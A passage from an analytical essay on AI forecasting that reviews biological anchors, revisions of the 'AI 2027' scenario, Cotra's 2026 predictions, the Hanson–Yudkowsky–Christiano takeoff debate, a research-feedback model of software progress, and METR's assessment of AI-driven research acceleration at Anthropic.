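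In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but thinks the method is still useful for setting limits on the date. If developers will be able to afford a crude and wasteful route by 2060, a cleverer route can only bring the date forward. This is a good answer to the complaint that AI may need less compute than the anchors imply, but it does not help if the crude route would never work, because then the date has no upper limit.

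Cotra's method arguably allows for different routes already, since it accounts for better algorithms and uses anchors that span 17 powers of ten. But that range is so wide that the forecast depends mostly on how the anchors are weighted, which is a matter of judgement.

The largest training runs have used over 10^26 FLOP, more than a hundred times the computation a human brain does while growing up. The resulting models can do some expert work but still fail at ordinary errands. So far, biology has been a poor guide to what a given amount of compute achieves. But Cotra was right that developers would spend enormous sums on compute and get much more capable models as a result.

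### "AI 2027" and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario of the near future based on extrapolated trends, war games and expert feedback. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but thought AI this capable would probably arrive later. Both can be true if the probability peaks early and then declines slowly over many years. Many readers, however, took 2027 as a firm prediction.

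In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after. At 65% of that pace, takeoff would begin after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end after about 51 months, in mid-2029.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, well short of the scenario's 85%. OpenAI's revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had published, which contained an error.

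The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned compute, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep compute from dominating. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in August, but it had dropped some of the older predictions, so the rise does not necessarily mean that progress had sped up. It also acknowledged a clear miss. In the scenario, China's government consolidates the country's AI companies by mid-2026, and nothing like that seems to have happened.

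The authors' expectations have changed much more than these grades. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the years by which two of them gave a 50% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
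| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 |

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved both dates about a year and a half earlier, mainly because of faster growth in time horizons. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 after all, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

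The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the speed-up. That implies AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the authors' model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. But the low end of METR's range was a 1.3-fold speed-up, for which the same calculation gives only about 1.2. The model may have failed badly, or the authors may have reacted strongly to a rough estimate.

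Good forecasters can revise in both directions. If they can tell which way they will revise next, they should revise now. Lifland's forecast dates got earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that each revision was too small.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Cotra's more recent forecasts cover a much shorter period. In her forecasts from the end of 2024, she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the 2025 survey and predicted revenue of only $17 billion. In January 2026, she guessed on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

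Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours in March because of a 12-hour estimate with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure, based on newer tasks, was 27 hours, which is within her January range and far below her March guess. The comparison is imperfect because she had doubted that METR could make tasks long enough to measure such horizons. Still, her January forecast stayed close to the trend, and she moved a long way from that forecast in March because of one uncertain measurement.

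Cotra also named ten tasks, predicting that AI would probably manage five of them by the end of 2026 and probably not the five harder ones. She scored them that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had progressed much faster in mathematics than she expected. Several systems had earned perfect scores at that year's Olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open research questions. Claude Fable had also finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. But Cotra found no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party, and a wedding for 100 guests was still well beyond AI's abilities.

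She judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. She had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI, so her estimate may overstate progress on messier work.

### Do experts beat a trend line?

The largest direct comparison comes from the 2022 tournament, in which 38 questions had been settled by mid-2025. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

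This comparison covers all 38 questions, including ones about nuclear weapons and climate technology. Many concerned rare events or slowly changing quantities, which simple rules predict well. The comparison is less clear for AI alone. In 2021, a forecast of no change on the MATH benchmark would have missed the next year's score by 43 percentage points, slightly more than the forecasters did, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

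Forecasters seem to do worse when they ignore an existing trend. In the 2025 survey, their forecasts were least accurate for Cybench, one of five benchmarks. Epoch AI read the reasons they gave and found that some had not extrapolated earlier scores, but had argued that the test was hard or that companies would be reluctant to report high scores. Judgement is more useful for choosing which trend to extend. Extending the long-run growth of time horizons gave a forecast of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent growth had been faster, which brought the forecast closer to METR's November result.

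### Which forecasts get counted

People remember striking successes, which makes forecasters look more accurate than they are. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario of the next five years that, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, later read like a slightly garbled history. That success helped make "AI 2027" famous. But many other people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and hardly anyone has gone back to check their predictions.

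A fairer record includes every forecast from one source. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions a year and grades them itself. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. It is hard to tell whether this is a good record because the predictions came without probabilities, and forecasters can raise their success rate by making safer predictions.

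Nobody can yet grade the forecasts that matter most, which are about when AI will match people at nearly everything. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Accuracy on short-term questions is not an obvious substitute for grading the long-term forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and how much danger they expected by 2100.

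## What cumulative progress implies for takeoff speed

A forecaster could correctly predict the year AI matches a company's human researchers and still not know whether it will take three months or thirty years to go far beyond them. People were arguing about takeoff speed long before there were language models to measure. Much of the argument has been about whether AI progress accumulates from many small advances, and whether that would make progress gradual.

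### Many small pieces or a few large ones

The economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff speed with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Hanson thinks that a capable mind consists mostly of a huge number of particular skills, facts and methods, each worth only a little. A project that tried to produce all of these alone would fall behind projects that bought, copied and shared most of theirs. He therefore expects every project to improve at roughly the speed of the whole field, and none to get so far ahead that it can ignore the others.

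This claim is about who gets ahead, and it is compatible with very fast growth for everyone. Hanson also pointed out that farming, and later industry, each made the economy grow many times faster than before. Another change of the same relative size would cut the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between a week and a month.

Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that a few changes to a mind may matter more than a large stock of content. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet only humans build rockets. He also argued that past trends stop being a guide once an AI improves its own program, because they all come from a period in which researchers' brains stayed the same, whereas such an AI improves the researcher as well as the product.

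Hanson replied with the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. The tools were years ahead of what others had, but the laboratory never gained a growing lead over the rest of the industry. Someone who expects a different outcome with AI has to show that AI's self-improvement loop is stronger than Engelbart's.

In 2018, Paul Christiano argued for a third view, that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy overnight, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to transform it more slowly. He made this testable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He argued that the jump from chimpanzees to humans was large because evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build a civilisation,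 which left large gains still available. AI developers constantly look for useful abilities, so they should leave fewer such gains.

Language models have given some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Two changes of method account for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the models learned their skills from an enormous amount of human writing, and rival companies have stayed close enough to overtake one another, as Hanson would have predicted. Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over four years before any faster doubling. That requires growth of 19% a year, and the economy has been growing by about 3%. If AI research takes off in the next year or two and the economy follows quickly, there may not be time for the slower doubling to come first.

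### Steady parts, sudden results

Even if Hanson is right that AI consists of many modest pieces, its usefulness may not grow gradually. Suppose an AI system needs ten components to do research, and developers finish one every year. If the system is useless without all ten, its value jumps from nothing to a great deal in the tenth year, even though the developers worked at a constant pace.

Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which physicists in Chicago built in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each layer made only a modest difference, but with the 57th the chain reaction could sustain itself. Each generation of neutrons was then about 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. The reaction would have died out if each generation had been 0.9994 times as large as the one before.

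AI research differs from a reactor in one important way, because people can stand in for the missing components. If AI does a share f of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, the research goes

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. With ten components of equal size, five of them double the pace. The eighth brings it to 5 times the original and the ninth to 10 times. The tenth removes the human limit altogether. So partial systems are useful, as Christiano expects, but the last few components still matter far more than the first few. A forecaster who tracked only research output would be surprised by the end of this process. One who tracked the components would not, just as planes' speed and range gave warning of the jump in Atlantic crossings.

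Christiano's argument is therefore strongest where a person can easily fill the gap. It is weaker for work that has to happen faster than people can follow, or that involves too many AI systems for people to check. Society can also react more abruptly than the technology changes, as Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?*.

Progress can also speed up without any jump. Feedback could produce ten years of progress in one year through a hundred ordinary steps, each slightly quicker than the last. Large jumps are rare in the historical record, and AI Impacts found none in the few computing trends it checked, but this is little evidence against a fast takeoff through small steps.

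### Closing the loop

The research production equation shows when such feedback would speed progress up. It gives the growth rate of efficiency A as

G = d × E^λ × A^(−β)

with E standing for research effort, λ for the gains from working in parallel and β for the growing difficulty of research.

While people do the research, E grows through hiring and chip purchases, and A has no direct effect on it. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When their efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so E = cA for some constant c. Substituting this gives

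G = d × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Progress therefore accelerates when the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With β = 1, that factor is 2^(1−r). At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and at r = 0.8, each takes about 15% longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

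| Gain in efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 27 months | 20 months | 15 months |
| 1,024-fold (10 doublings) | 81 months | 40 months | 23 months |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 34 years | 80 months | 29 months |

At r = 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 31 months. That cannot happen, so r must fall at some point as algorithms approach their limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

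Most published estimates of r for software have ranges that span 1, so they do not determine which column applies. But progress could still come in a burst if r is below 1, because in all three columns efficiency improves 32-fold in less than the roughly 38 months it would take if it tripled every year. At first, how fast AI researchers are when they take over matters as much as whether the loop strengthens.

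The value of r also does not determine how sharply progress accelerates. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5, but each doubling takes only 13% less time than the last.

### What could hold the loop back

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that better software could set off an explosion of this kind even if nobody built another chip. Their argument depends on r being above 1 for AI software, which they thought plausible given the record of past improvements. The most common objection is that researchers also need chips to run experiments, and adding AI researchers does not add chips.

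In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effective effort by only 46% (2^0.55). In the loop, E then grows in proportion to A^0.55 instead of A, so progress accelerates only if 0.55 × r exceeds 1, which requires r above about 1.8. Most estimates of r for software are lower.

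One reply is that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a test that used to need 1,000 chips now needs 500, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many tests, and the threshold for r falls back to 1. This holds for experiments at a fixed level of performance, but not if researchers learn mostly from experiments near the size of the largest model they can train, because those use as many chips as ever. The same distinction explains why Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how well staff and compute replace each other differ.

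Work that AI cannot do also limits the speed of takeoff. If people still do 10% of the research work at their old speed, research can go at most 10 times as fast, however many AI researchers the chips can run. This limit disappears only when AI can do all the work, so a company could spend a long time with very capable AI systems that still have to wait for human decisions.

Training also takes time, which slows the acceleration but does not stop it. If each new model needs a three-month training run, new generations cannot arrive more than four times a year. But developers can shorten the run by giving up part of an efficiency gain. When efficiency quadruples, for instance, they can train for half as long and still have twice the effective compute.

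### From more code to faster research

The clearest public sign of AI's help with research is the amount of code it writes. Anthropic's staff merged about eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Suppose, as a simple model, that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that their output is proportional to the square root of the product of their code and their other work. If they now produce eight times as much code but get no help with their other work, they become √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

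The gain in output depends little on how well code can replace other work. It is 2.7-fold if code is a poor substitute (an elasticity of 0.5) and 2.9-fold if it is a good one (an elasticity of 2). The speed-up needed to produce eight times the code varies much more. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time away from coding, so AI must have sped up each hour of coding about 23-fold. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a speed-up of less than fivefold is enough. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers would want at most twice as much code as before, so an eightfold rise rules out this case unless much of the new code is worth very little.

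Some of it probably is. In a randomised METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines of code for a task when they could use AI. People are also more likely to build things they would not have bothered with before when code is easier to produce. The table shows how this changes the estimate, using Greenblatt's weights and holding compute constant.

| Assumption about the extra code | Gain in researchers' output | Gain in the pace of software research |
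|---|---|---|
| All of it is as useful as before | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| AI uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same job | 2.1-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Half of what remains is also worthless | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |

Help with reading, planning or analysing results would raise all these figures. The figures apply only to software research, which is one source of better models among others, so the effect on overall progress would be even smaller.

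### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders seldom see enough of an AI company's data to measure its pace of progress directly. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR tried to measure it from inside the company. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

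METR runs on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released but did not test those models itself.

The main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

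Including the unreleased models changed the result. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The newer internal scores make that reading much harder to defend.

METR estimated from all its evidence together that the pace had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and the team was not unanimous. In August, Anthropic had published a document stating that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

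When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 would also make the speed-up look larger, because the later rate is measured against the earlier one.

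METR estimated that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up but called the estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest.

AI was still mostly helping human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. AI had not yet made major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs of this.

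In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers little weight. METR had good reason to, because developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

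Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving its models and making them safe.

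Readers can partly check the 1.9, because METR published its method and range, but they have to take the 80% almost entirely on trust. The 80% matters more for takeoff, because a speed-up that came from AI should grow with each better model, while one that came from hiring and better training methods could fade.

The assessment also bears on Anthropic's safety rules, which set a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

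### How much of the speed-up is AI?

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster researchers must be if METR is right. If training compute and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

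If researchers and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, researchers' labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that the gain needed by now is about tenfold. Everything a researcher does, including reading and thinking, would have to go ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

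A tenfold gain is close to what staff reported in the Slack polls but far above the 1.5- to 2.8-fold gain that the code figures imply. Part of the gap may reflect real change, because the code figures come from the spring and the polls from October. The code figures also leave out any help with other work. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold gain very unlikely. So either AI became much more useful to researchers within six months, or it explains less of the speed-up than METR thinks.

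Tadepalli argues that AI's share is smaller, at less than half. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute. If labour and research compute both rose by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, using Greenblatt's weights. Multiplying METR's 80% by that figure gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion. The correction is sensible, but the incentive alone does not show how much research compute Anthropic added.

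nostalgebraist raises a more basic challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time benefit a year later.

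That would explain the 1.4-fold figure across all developers, since the others' progress had already sped up. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. If Anthropic was catching up, its scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate. If AI is driving the gains, the line should bend upwards, and so should OpenAI's and Google's as their own models improve.

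Davidson splits the loop into three steps. Better models provide more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, while the second needs only a small revision. Doubling the pace without running short of experiments rules out the most extreme claims about compute, but a shortage could still appear later. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The public version also omits the details of that finding.

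Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI's role should think the third step is stronger, because the same research effort must then have produced more progress than expected. This is right for the past year, but it doesn't mean returns will stay high, since the switch to reinforcement learning may be a one-time gain.

### Using data from before the loop began

The equation shows roughly how a one-time boost would affect progress. Suppose efficiency was tripling every year with β = 1, and a new tool raises research effort enough to double the pace but doesn't improve after that. Researchers then use up the easier discoveries sooner, and the pace falls back towards its old level. After a year it is still 20% above the old rate, or about 50% above if β = 0.4.

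If Anthropic's pace has stayed near double for a year, something must have kept adding to it. Either AI that kept improving or rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning or experiments would do that, so it is important to know how much each contributed.

Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Nobody can tell from a year of benchmark scores whether it will compound. In the table for the closed loop, the first two doublings take 7.5 months at r = 1.2 and 8.6 months at r = 0.8. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the speed-up is far too wide for us to detect that difference. By the fifth doubling the two cases are almost a year apart, but a forecast would be of little use by then.

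Older data have a different weakness, which is that they come from years when AI contributed almost nothing to research, so they contain no examples of effort rising because A rose. Anyone who extends the 2019–2025 trend assumes that effort will keep growing at the rate hiring and investment allowed in those years. The loop makes that rate too low, though a chip shortage could make it too high.

A forecaster can do better by tracking the parts of the loop separately: how much of the research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments, and how much efficiency improves for a given amount of both. Only the companies have most of these figures. METR's time horizons for public models are a poor substitute, because companies use their best models for research before releasing them, and never release some of them. A change of pace inside a company would therefore show up late in the public trend.
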